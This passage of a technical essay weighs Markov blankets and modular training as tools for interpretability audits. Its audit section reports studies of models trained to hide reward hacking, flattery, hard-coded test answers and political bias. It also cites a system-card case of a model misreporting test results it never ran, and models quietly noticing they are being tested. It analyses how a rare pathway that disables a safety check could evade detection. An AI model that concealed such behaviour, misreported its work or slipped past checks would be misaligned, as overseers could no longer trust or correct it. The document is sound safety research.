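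Neither reply argues that a real boundary can be inferred from a blanket alone. Ramstead doesn't claim that the boundary is more than part of a model, and Seth and colleagues take the added mechanisms as the evidence that it is real.

This objection is weaker for a trained network in one respect, because the network's wiring is known, while the graph of a brain is a hypothesis. But an analyst still has to choose the inputs and the variables, and the choice of variables can affect whether they are independent. In the earlier example with two features mixed across two neurons, the features were independent of each other and the neurons were not, although both descriptions were accurate.

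The hammer's counterpart in a network is also an unrelated unit, one that sends signals to the same later unit as a module does. This unrelated unit belongs to the module's ordinary blanket but not to its interventional one.

### Missing connections in systems with feedback

Friston's reasoning also assumes that if the inside and outside have no direct connection, they are independent given the interface. D-separation guarantees this in a graph without cycles, but brains and organisms contain many feedback loops.

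Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, tested the assumption on a network of six units, each with the value +1 or −1. The inside units and outside units connect only through the blanket units. At each step one unit updates at random, with

P(unit i becomes +1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2hᵢ)), where hᵢ = Σ Jᵢⱼ · sⱼ

Here sⱼ is the current value of unit j and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of unit j's influence on unit i. After many steps, the probabilities of the network's states stop changing. Because the network has only six units, Aguilera and colleagues could calculate these probabilities exactly, so estimation error can't explain the result.

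When all the connections had the same strength, the inside and outside shared 0 bits of information given the blanket. Any two connected units then influenced each other equally, which put the system in equilibrium. Aguilera and colleagues next drew the strengths at random in each of 10,000 networks, so that one unit could influence another more than it was influenced in return. The same connections were missing, but the inside and outside now generally shared information given the blanket. The amount tended to grow with the system's distance from equilibrium, measured by how different its behaviour would look if time ran backwards. Living things are far from equilibrium, so we can't assume they have blankets.

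They reached the same conclusion for a pair of linked chaotic systems. An earlier paper had found a blanket there only after approximating the true distribution with a Gaussian.

Virgo, Rosas and Biehl illustrate the reason with an example in a commentary published alongside Bruineberg and colleagues. A friend hands you a phone number on paper, and you memorise it and put the paper in a box. The number is now in your memory and in the box, but not in anything you currently see or do. If the "number" is a single fair bit, your memory and the paper share one bit of information given the present state of your senses and muscles, but none given the full history of those states, because that history includes the moment when you read the paper. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl therefore suggest using the history of the interface as the blanket. This works because giving every variable a separate node for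 each moment turns a system with feedback into a graph without cycles.

Aguilera and colleagues point out that both of their models have only six variables. Other researchers have suggested that blankets are more common in large systems, but Aguilera and colleagues regard this as speculation.

A single forward pass through a network has no feedback, so the step that fails for brains is valid here, although a dense network has few missing connections to apply it to. Something like the phone number problem can still arise when a chatbot processes a long text, because two groups of units at the latest token may both hold information that attention heads copied from an earlier token, even if no unit between them holds it now. This is another reason for a blanket to include activations at earlier positions.

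### Boundaries that move

Researchers in AI alignment have debated whether Markov blankets could define the edge of an agent, and one objection was that agents move. Suppose a graph has a node for every place at every moment, and an agent walks left or right depending on what it sees. Any fixed set of nodes will either miss the agent on some occasions or include places where it isn't. Knowing which way the agent went doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the whole distribution, not of one outcome. The modeller could instead use a single node for the agent at each moment, wherever it is, but this requires already knowing what the agent is, which the blanket was supposed to reveal.

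A defender of blankets replied that a blanket can consist of any random variables, including ones calculated from many nodes in the original graph. For example, "the temperature at the agent's skin" is a well-defined variable even though the skin could be in many places. The critic accepted this and withdrew the assumption that a blanket must correspond neatly to a causal graph.

The reply may make it hard to say which of these calculated variables are the agent's inputs and which are its outputs. It also doesn't explain how to find the skin, since someone could know that the conditions at the skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

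*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* presents an algorithm that labels each element of a system as inside, blanket or outside. It is designed to find moving boundaries as well as fixed ones, so an element's label can change from one moment to the next, but an element can only go from inside to outside by passing through the blanket. Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each of four simulated systems and kept the run with the best score for each system, using a score that favours simple descriptions.

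One system was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in from one side knocks a ball out on the other. An older method with fixed labels always found one object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm found two main solutions:

| | Inside | Blanket | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common solution | the swinging balls, on either side | balls in the middle of a collision | the resting balls |
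| Second most common | the swinging balls on the right | the resting balls | the swinging balls on the left |

Both solutions describe the same motion, and Beck and Ramstead note that people also tend to see the cradle in these two ways.

For a flame travelling along a fuse, the region labelled as inside moved with the burning zone, had blankets at its front and back, and disappeared when the flame went out. Some runs labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object instead, but they scored worse. This test counters the common criticism that blankets can't describe a flame because its material keeps changing.

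The meaning of the labels is less clear in the other two tests. In one, a single point moves chaotically between two loops. The algorithm labelled it "object" on one loop and "environment" on the other, so the labels marked phases of behaviour rather than separate things. In the other test, particles organised themselves into something like a cell. The algorithm was allowed up to 11 objects and found five: an early disordered state, two stages of the membrane and two stages of the nucleus.

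Beck and Ramstead judge these results mainly by whether the labels look sensible, because the systems have no agreed correct partition. They concede that a system has far too many blankets for the definition alone to pick out objects, so they add a preference for simple descriptions. They don't claim that the chosen labels have metaphysical significance. They also warn that this version of the algorithm isn't reliable for prediction, partly because it treats nonlinear effects as noise.

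Modules in a language model could move in a similar way. Suppose a group of features represents a person's name. The name may be the third token in one text and the tenth in another, so a blanket made of activations at fixed positions would fit only some texts. An analyst could use "the activations at the name's position" as variables, but would first have to locate the name in each text. The units involved may also change with the input, for example when ReLUs switch off.

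Labels that change from layer to layer, instead of from moment to moment, might handle such cases. But Beck and Ramstead's algorithm assumes that the same rules apply at every moment, whereas each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights. An analyst would need to give each layer its own rules, and could take them from the known weights instead of estimating them.

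## Training networks so that boundaries exist

Besides looking for boundaries in a trained network, a developer can build them in by restricting which units connect or which examples change which weights. Setting a weight to exactly zero removes an arrow from the graph, which guarantees any independence that follows from the missing arrow. A small weight gives approximate independence at best. Restricting which examples change which weights does not guarantee any independence while the network runs.

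### How far sparsity shrinks a blanket

In the dense digit classifier, the blanket of a unit in the first hidden layer contains 1,039 other units. Suppose training leaves each hidden unit with only k incoming and k outgoing connections. A first-layer unit then has k parents and k children, and each child has k − 1 other parents, so the blanket contains at most

k + k + k(k − 1) = k² + k

units. It can be smaller, because two children may share a parent and the layer has only 127 other units.

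| Connections kept on each side | Largest possible blanket |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 8 | 72 |
| 16 | 159 |
| All | 1,039 |

Sparsity alone shrinks a group's blanket much less. Suppose the module is the earlier candidate, half of each hidden layer, and every unit keeps four randomly placed connections on each side. A second-layer unit outside the module then has only about a 6 per cent chance of having no parents inside it. The module's blanket still contains nearly all of the other 128 hidden units.

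The connections also have to stay within the module. Suppose each half of the network has its own five outputs and no connection crosses between the halves. If a half's outputs count as members, its blanket is just the pixels that feed it, at most 64 × 4 = 256. Unlike in the dense network, those pixels are also an interventional blanket, because no intervention on the other half can change the module. If both halves fed the same output, that output would be a collider, and each half's ordinary blanket would include units from the other.

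### A penalty on weights between clusters

Filan and colleagues tried training simple networks to have clusterable weights and lost little accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, asked whether such training also makes a network easier to interpret. They divide the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix into k matching clusters and define clusterability as

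C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over pairs i, j in the same cluster) / (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over all pairs)

For clusters of equal size, chance gives 1/k. When a clustering algorithm split an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in two, it scored 0.6, compared with 0.5 for chance, so about 40 per cent of the squared weight crossed between the clusters. To raise the score, Golechha and colleagues add a term to the training loss:

L = L_CE − λ · C

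L_CE is the usual prediction error, and λ sets the strength of the new term. The clusters are arbitrary blocks of equal size, chosen before training, because starting from clusters found by an algorithm gave no lasting advantage. Most of the experiments use four clusters.

Fine-tuning Pythia-70m, a small language model, with this term for two passes through the data raised its clusterability from 0.60 to 0.98 with two clusters and from 0.24 to 0.97 with four. A one-layer transformer trained with the term on modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, solved the task completely with every component fully clustered.

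The arrows between clusters disappear only when the score is exactly 1, and only within that matrix. At Pythia's score of 0.98, the typical weight between the two clusters is still about 13 per cent of the typical weight inside them, and many weak connections can together carry a lot of information. A module several layers deep would also need its clusters to line up from one matrix to the next.

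Golechha and colleagues tested whether a cluster was sufficient for a task by setting all the others to zero, and whether it was necessary by switching off only that cluster. In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. But clusters in an ordinary network also specialised in particular classes. In a version of Google's Gemma fine-tuned on chemistry questions, clusters did not specialise by topic, whether or not training included the extra term, and the model trained with it performed worse.

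The GPT-2 results are harder to interpret. For about 80 per cent of the test examples, no single module in the modular model could handle the example alone, a far higher share than in the ordinary model. The main text and an appendix give different readings of a figure from a related experiment, and neither is safe to rely on. The main text says that, for most examples, only one or two of the modular model's clusters can solve the example alone, while the appendix says that three often can.

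Golechha and colleagues found smaller circuits in the clustered networks, but no extra specialisation overall. They pruned each CIFAR-10 network down to the connections it needed for one class at a time, and the ordinary network's circuits had 61 per cent more parameters on average than the clustered network's. They argue that the clustered network must have reorganised itself, because only 1,024 of its 271,424 parameters connect different clusters. That count may be wrong, since four clusters in a 64-by-64 matrix leave 3,072 weights between them, but even 3,072 is only 1.1 per cent of the parameters. The argument assumes that the circuits are much larger than the set of suppressed weights.

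The lack of specialisation is less surprising given that the loss rewards separation but does not reward placing the boundary between two tasks.

### Short connections in small agents

An older approach, brain-inspired modular training, gives each neuron a position in space and penalizes each connection in proportion to its length. Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced it in *Seeing is Believing* (2023). They conjectured that brains are more modular than artificial networks because position matters in a brain, whereas swapping neurons within a fully connected layer doesn't change the loss. Their method produced visibly modular networks on simple tasks such as computing formulas.

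Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. Their agents moved around small grids, either avoiding obstacles in two or three dimensions or fetching the correct one of two keys. Each policy network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The added cost was

λ · Σ log((dᵢⱼ − s) · |wᵢⱼ| + 1)

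where dᵢⱼ is the distance between two neurons, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them and s adjusts how much length matters relative to size. The logarithm makes one large weight cheaper than two small ones with the same total, which encourages sparsity. During training, an algorithm also swapped the positions of important neurons whenever this lowered the cost. Soligo and colleagues then pruned the smallest weights and trained the network further without the penalty.

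The networks split into modules by direction of movement. For example, the horizontal coordinates of objects fed into the left and right actions. With a strong enough penalty, no connections remained between the modules in the two obstacle games, so those modules are independent given their inputs.

Damaging the modules confirmed what they did. Setting all of one module's parameters to −50 cut forward and backward moves by 83 per cent in a three-dimensional game, and doing the same to a module in a key game cut up and down moves by 95 per cent. In a key-game network trained with a lighter penalty, disabling the two modules cut moves along their own axes by 91 and 42 per cent.

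By the time modules first appeared, the success rate had fallen by 11.4 per cent in the two-dimensional obstacle game, 12.5 per cent in the three-dimensional one and 0.8 per cent in the key game. Training took 17 per cent longer on average, but the final networks had at most about a tenth of the usual number of parameters.

Sparsity was useful even when it didn't divide a network into modules. An agent trained to play Pong developed a single module, but its few remaining connections showed that it relied heavily on its opponent's position, so it would do badly against an opponent that moved differently. Soligo and colleagues removed that input and retrained the agent with only a minor loss in performance.

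### Correlation without communication

In the key game, both modules used the identity of the target key at every penalty strength because each needed it to perform its task. A shared input like this makes modules dependent even if they exchange no information, as with the separate counts of ducks and shadows in one picture.

Giving each module its own inputs doesn't solve the problem if the inputs are themselves related, as the two sides of a photograph are through its overall brightness. Suppose each module copies one of two Gaussian inputs with correlation ρ. The modules then share

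−½ · log₂(1 − ρ²)

bits, which is about 1.2 bits for a correlation of 0.9. No penalty on weights can remove this dependence, which comes from the data. The inputs have to be part of the blanket.

### Weight-sparse transformers

The largest test of sparse wiring so far is OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

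They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a target, freezing everything else at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall prediction error. Deleting just that circuit from the model severely damaged performance on its task.

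The string-closing circuit is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the position where the string ends. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The circuit's wiring blanket extends beyond the circuit, but a person could list it by hand. In the harder task of counting nested brackets, six channels have 283 outside connections, and the circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

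*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable models. As an alternative, they train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In early tests, changing the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translating that change into the dense model altered the dense model's answer as expected. But a blanket in the sparse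 model is not necessarily a blanket in the dense one, which still has all its connections.

### How the residual stream reconnects modules

Two modules with no connections within any layer can still affect each other from one layer to the next through the residual stream. Suppose one coordinate of the stream holds x. In layer 1, module A adds a to it, and in layer 2, module B reads x + a. Any change in A's output therefore changes B's input by the same amount, even though no weight matrix connects A to B.

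One shared coordinate can create many such links. If four neurons in each of 12 layers read a coordinate, a first-layer neuron that writes to it can directly affect 44 later neurons. Gao and colleagues limit how many coordinates each neuron reads and writes, but they don't force the stream to be sparse.

Treating the stream's coordinates as variables gives a more manageable blanket. Consider an MLP neuron that reads four coordinates and writes to four, each of which receives contributions from three other neurons in the same layer. Leaving out rescaling, its blanket contains at most

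- the four values it reads,
- the four updated values it helps to produce,
- the four earlier values of those coordinates, and
- the 12 other neurons that write to them.

Two modules can stay separate over many layers if neither reads a coordinate of the residual stream that the other writes to, and if attention doesn't carry information between their coordinates. The separation is only approximate, because the rescaling steps typically divide the whole stream vector by a measure of its size, so a write to any coordinate slightly changes what every module reads.

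### Choosing which examples train which part

Gradient routing leaves the wiring alone and controls where learning happens. Ordinary training sends a gradient backwards through the network to work out how each weight should change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply that signal by a mask that depends on the example:

routed gradient at v = Σ α(v, u) · (routed gradient at u) · ∂u/∂v

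The sum runs over the units u that v feeds into. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting an α to 0 blocks learning along that connection. The forward computation doesn't change, so the method doesn't guarantee independence between activations.

Gradient routing can divide content cleanly between parts of a network. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them, routing the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other. They added a penalty that encouraged small values in the code. A separate decoder that saw only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The halves are not statistically independent, though. If each is active only for its own digits, activity in one implies that the other is silent, so they share about one bit of information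 or more.

Localising a capability in chosen neurons can still leave the rest of the network dependent on them. In a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to chosen MLP neurons and then deleted those neurons. The prediction error rose by 1.69 on virology texts but by 1.94 on general text, so the rest of the model had come to depend on the deleted neurons. After brief retraining on general text and two virology examples, the remaining increases were 0.18 on virology texts and 0.03 on general text. The deletion had removed something specific to virology, but this became clear only after the retraining.

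Later versions train the rest of the network to work without the removable part. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve some neurons and attention heads for a topic and set them to zero while training on examples labelled as unrelated. They localised biology knowledge in a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, but the model learned general knowledge 6 per cent more slowly. After they deleted the biology part, recovering the lost ability took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 13 million for a standard method that removes knowledge after training. Less knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

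Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, build separate modules into each MLP layer. The output of a layer is

h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is a core that always runs, the other Eᵢ are small modules for particular topics, and each mᵢ is 1 or 0. Modules in the same layer exchange nothing, and a module that is off has no effect, both by construction. But the active modules all receive the same input, and their outputs go into the same residual stream, which every module in the next layer reads. The formula guarantees that an operator can remove a module, and it says nothing about screening off a module that is running.

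Roland and colleagues measure a model's performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same prediction error. In a small model trained on children's stories, this fraction was 0.94 for general stories and 0.95 for the topics whose modules were on. It was much lower for removed topics, such as 0.61 for stories about deadlines. They also trained models with up to 5 billion parameters on real texts, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Across sizes, the results stayed close to those of models never trained on the removed topics.

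When only half of the training data had labels, an 800-million-parameter model scored 0.60 on removed topics, compared with 0.85 after filtering out the labelled examples. Roland and colleagues suggest that a module that already specialises in a topic also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled texts. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends routing to reinforcement learning on models with up to 8 billion parameters, using removable adapters on a frozen model. Its labels come from monitors that systematically miss some cases, which is harder to handle than labels missing at random.

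### Experts that can work alone

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The experts it doesn't pick contribute exactly zero by construction, so they have no outgoing arrows for that token. This almost never happens to neurons in GPT-2.

Splitting a network into experts, as ordinary mixture-of-experts models do, mostly doesn't produce modules. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) grouped experts by how the router used them and predicted each group's role before disabling any experts. It counted an effect only if disabling a group did more than disabling the same number of random experts. Most of the apparent modularity disappeared under this test. How often the router used a group predicted neither its importance nor its selectivity, and the most heavily used experts were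 redundant.

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trains for separable experts directly. For each document, the router averages its scores for each expert over all the tokens and keeps a pool of the highest-scoring experts. It then selects experts for every token in that document only from this pool. The training needs the boundaries between documents but no topic labels. The model has 128 experts per layer, including one that always runs, and uses eight for each token. Wang and colleagues compared it with a standard model that had the same architecture and training data.

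| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five text-generation tests | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues describe EMO and the standard model as matching, though EMO is 0.8 to 1.9 points behind on four of the five. EMO does much better than the standard model when most experts are removed. Keeping only the 25 per cent of experts most relevant to a subject lowered EMO's score by about 1 point and the standard model's by about 10. With 12.5 per cent, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. EMO's experts also grouped by topics such as health or politics, whereas the standard model's grouped by word type, such as prepositions.

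A deleted expert can't influence anything, so a subset of experts running alone is independent of the rest by construction. But in the full model, the experts in a pool still communicate through attention, the always-active expert and the residual stream. The pools also overlap and vary in size from document to document, so they don't give a single partition of the network.

Training experts separately from the beginning doesn't remove the shared parts either. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) trains one expert per domain and then merges them into one model. The merged model performs almost as well with four of its five experts active as with all five. In the later stages of training, however, learning new behaviour in each domain also required changing the layers that all the experts share.

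## Whether a partition would help an interpretability audit

A partition is useful to an auditor only if it helps uncover unwanted behaviour or supports a stronger conclusion about what a model can't do. A literature search in December 2026 found no audit that used a partition into Markov blankets. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from experiments on the tools auditors use now and from reasoning about what a blanket would add to them.

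### Auditing games

Researchers test auditing tools with games in which they train a model to have a secret behaviour or aim, and auditors who don't know the secret try to find it. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model's secret aim was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, which is known as reward hacking. Three of the four human teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

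Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave the same game to AI agents in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved it in 13 per cent of attempts and tended to fixate on early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent.

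Testing tools on a single model gives little evidence of how well they work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. They used 14 secret behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected results. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate discreet answers or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions.

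The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. Each combination of tool and target had 16 runs.

| Extra tool | Secrets found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
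| Starting the model's answer for it, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behaviour tester | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they don't use the model's internals. They also depend on a second model that writes varied prompts. Without it, the same techniques did no better than plain chat.

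White-box tools, which use a model's internals, helped most on the easiest targets. These models had learned from documents and had been trained against confession only by imitating discreet answers. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate on them from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. The tools made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same training against confession, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models that had the stricter training. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

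In one case, a sparse autoencoder helped the agent find a hidden bias against AI regulation. With plain chat, the agent found the bias in one run out of 16. With the autoencoder's features for AI governance and criticism of government, it asked about AI policy and found the bias in eight runs. With each of two black-box tools, it found the bias in 15. In another case, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming almost directly indicated the hard-coding habit, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces relevant evidence without improving the investigation.

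*Pando* (2026) also notes that an apparent gain from reading activations may only reflect better questioning, if ordinary questions could have revealed the behaviour. To control for this, the benchmark gives agents the same ten questions and answers, with or without white-box output, and has them predict the model's decisions on new inputs. When the models' explanations of their decisions were faithful, black-box prompting matched or beat every white-box method.

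### Reading activations before a release

Developers also use white-box tools on models they are about to release, when nobody knows in advance what an audit should find. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Anthropic used these descriptions in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers found cases in which the model treated a conversation as a test without mentioning it, and they corroborated such findings with other methods. Agents with the tool also beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

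Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) reports a behavioural audit of about 4,100 investigations, in which two investigator models each explored about 2,100 scenarios. In a narrower white-box analysis, an agent with a natural language autoencoder reviewed transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, and humans reviewed the patterns that emerged. In one transcript, the model reported that its new game strategy "wins decisively" in test runs, although it had no means of running code. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations at that point referred to an invented experiment. Anthropic found no sign of significant misalignment in the reviewed patterns.

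The same tools did much worse in an experiment with checkable answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted, such as a coding error caused by misleading parameter names. For each one, an agent edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. A second agent, given the transcript, predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also make five calls to a tool that reads activations. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the two target models or any of the three families of predictor.

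The tool outputs usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other, which is directly relevant to Markov blankets. Karvonen and colleagues point out that audit findings often imply such a cause. A report that a model regarded a permissions bypass as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have refrained. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes a related complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2. White-box scoring linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, but the system card gives little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

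The two sets of results don't strictly conflict. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting a behaviour by narrow training may leave unusually clear traces, which would give tools an advantage in auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of their behaviours were simpler than those examined in system cards.

Screening off may also be the wrong measure of a tool's usefulness. The text of a transcript determines every activation, so an activation readout adds 0 bits of information to the text. The readout can still be valuable because it lets a reader use information they could never work out from the text. Conditional mutual information doesn't measure this benefit because it doesn't depend on how hard information is to extract.

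### Narrowing the search

A partition could help an auditor decide where to look. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe this choice as a central bottleneck, because an auditor often starts with a broad question and thousands of features per layer. A partition would reduce the work if the behaviour being audited depended mainly on one part, that part were much smaller than the network, and the auditor could identify it.

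An observational blanket, estimated from recorded activations, partly supports the first premise, but only for the recorded inputs. An approximate blanket is good enough for this purpose because a poor lead mostly just wastes time. An interventional blanket would add evidence about which units cause the behaviour and which are only correlated with it.

A partition doesn't label its parts, so the auditor still has to work out what each one does. In the chest X-ray and bias-removal experiments, people had to interpret the clusters or features before they could use them. Smaller circuits, like those that Golechha and colleagues found in clustered networks, leave less to analyze once someone has chosen a task, but they don't help the auditor choose which task to examine.

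Existing methods already narrow the search considerably. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system looks for features that respond differently to different groups of prompts, then has a language model screen the candidates. In tests with language families, the screening kept between 0.2 and 4.0 per cent of the candidates, reducing their number by a factor of 25 to 500. By comparison, a partition into ten equal parts would make the search ten times smaller if the auditor picked the right part. Such strict screening may discard relevant features, but a partition can also exclude them by putting a boundary in the wrong place.

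### Checking only an interface

Suppose one part of a model plans and another part writes. An auditor might ignore the planner's internal workings and watch only what it sends out through its interface with the rest of the model. This is safe if all of the planner's influence passes through that interface, and practical if the interface is small and the auditor can interpret it.

An observational blanket doesn't establish the safety premise. For example, the prompt is an observational blanket for the planner, but monitoring the prompt doesn't show what the planner sends. An approximate blanket has the same flaw and can also let some information bypass it. An interventional test in which the analyst changes the planner supports the premise for the settings tested, though the analyst may still be unable to interpret the interface.

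Auditors already read one interface of this kind when they use natural language autoencoders to describe the residual stream between two layers. A 100-token text would give them 100 descriptions to read at each layer. The descriptions also lose information, and a signal could pass at a position nobody reads. A functional module's interface would be an improvement if it used only a few coordinates of the stream. The string-closing circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse model has only 41 outside connections, so a small interface is possible in a small network trained to be sparse.

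### Claiming that one part can't affect another

A safety argument might depend on the claim that the part of a model that reads web pages can't affect the part that approves payments. For this to be true, the first part must not influence the second on any permitted input, either directly or through other parts of the model.

Even a perfect Markov blanket wouldn't by itself establish that one part of a network can't influence another. It shows that any influence between them must pass through the blanket, but a lot of influence could still get through. The auditor also has to show that the first part can't change the blanket, or that the blanket can't change the second part.

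An observational blanket is weaker evidence for the claim, because two connected parts can share 0 bits of information once something that determines both is known. An approximate blanket limits only the average dependence between the parts. The interventional definition covers every setting of the outside, as the claim requires, but experiments can only sample those settings. If 100,000 randomly chosen settings show no effect, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 settings drawn the same way would show one, but can't conclude that none would.

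Missing connections can justify the stronger claim if they leave no route from one part to the other. Switching a module off can also justify it, as in the models of Roland and colleagues. In both cases the guarantee comes from the design, and the auditor only has to check that the software implements that design.

### Carrying findings over to an updated model

Developers update models often, and repeating a whole audit each time is expensive. Anthropic had a version of this problem with Claude Mythos 5.1, because all the activations in its white-box analysis came from an early snapshot. If an update changed only one part of the model, an auditor might be able to keep the findings about the other parts.

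Audit results for one part of a network still apply after an update only if the part's weights stay the same and the values that reach it stay within the range already tested. With an exact interventional blanket, the part's response to a given interface value depends only on its own weights, so retraining the rest of the network can't change that response. If the blanket is only approximate, a weak outside influence may grow after the update. An observational blanket doesn't guarantee that the response will stay the same, because it depends on the distribution of activations, and retraining one part can change that distribution everywhere.

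Suppose a part doubles a number m, and an auditor has tested it for m between 0 and 10. The part also contains a unit that becomes active only when m exceeds 20. After an update elsewhere in the network, m sometimes reaches 25. The old findings are still correct for values up to 10, but they don't cover 25. The auditor would have to record the tested range of every interface and check after each update whether values still fall within it.

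Ordinary fine-tuning can change weights throughout a network, so the condition on the weights will often fail. The auditor's immediate question is what the update changed, and a simpler way to investigate that is to compare activations before and after fine-tuning. This requires both versions of the model but no partition. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an agent that made this comparison inferred the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than agents that relied on prompting.

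Some findings about one model don't hold even for a closely related one. The white-box score for awareness of being tested rose from 35 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.1 to 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, according to figures cheema quotes.

### A pathway used once in a million inputs

The most dangerous behaviour may be very rare. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats misalignment that appears only in certain contexts separately from pervasive misalignment, and lists as a limitation that the context-specific kind may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

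Suppose a pathway between two modules is active on one input in a million and switches off a safety check whenever it is active. The probability that n random inputs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the pathway's frequency. For p = 0.000001 and n = 100,000, this is about 0.90. The recordings would then contain no trace of the pathway, and no statistical method could recover it from them.

Larger samples don't fully solve the problem, because the pathway also contributes very little to the average. Let A record whether the pathway is active, and suppose that M screens the module T off perfectly whenever it is not. Then

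I(T; rest | M) ≤ U(A) + p · k

where U(A) is the entropy of A and k is the largest number of bits that the two sides can share given M while the pathway is active. If the pathway only signals that it is on, k is zero and the leak is at most the entropy of A.

| Pathway active on | Chance that 100,000 random inputs miss it | Largest leak from an on/off signal | Random inputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
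|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0015 bits | 30,000 |
| 1 input in 100,000 | 0.37 | 0.00018 bits | 300,000 |
| 1 input in a million | 0.90 | 0.00002 bits | 3 million |

With a tolerance of 0.01 bits, a leak more than 400 times as large as the one in the last row would pass. Even if the pathway carried 1,000 bits each time it opened, the average would be only about 0.001 bits. Yet a service that handles a billion requests with the same mix of inputs would switch off its safety check about 1,000 times.

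An observational blanket can therefore look intact when the exception matters most. Lowering the tolerance wouldn't help much, because estimation errors would usually be far larger than 0.00002 bits. If the blanket contains the prompt, the leak is exactly zero at any frequency.

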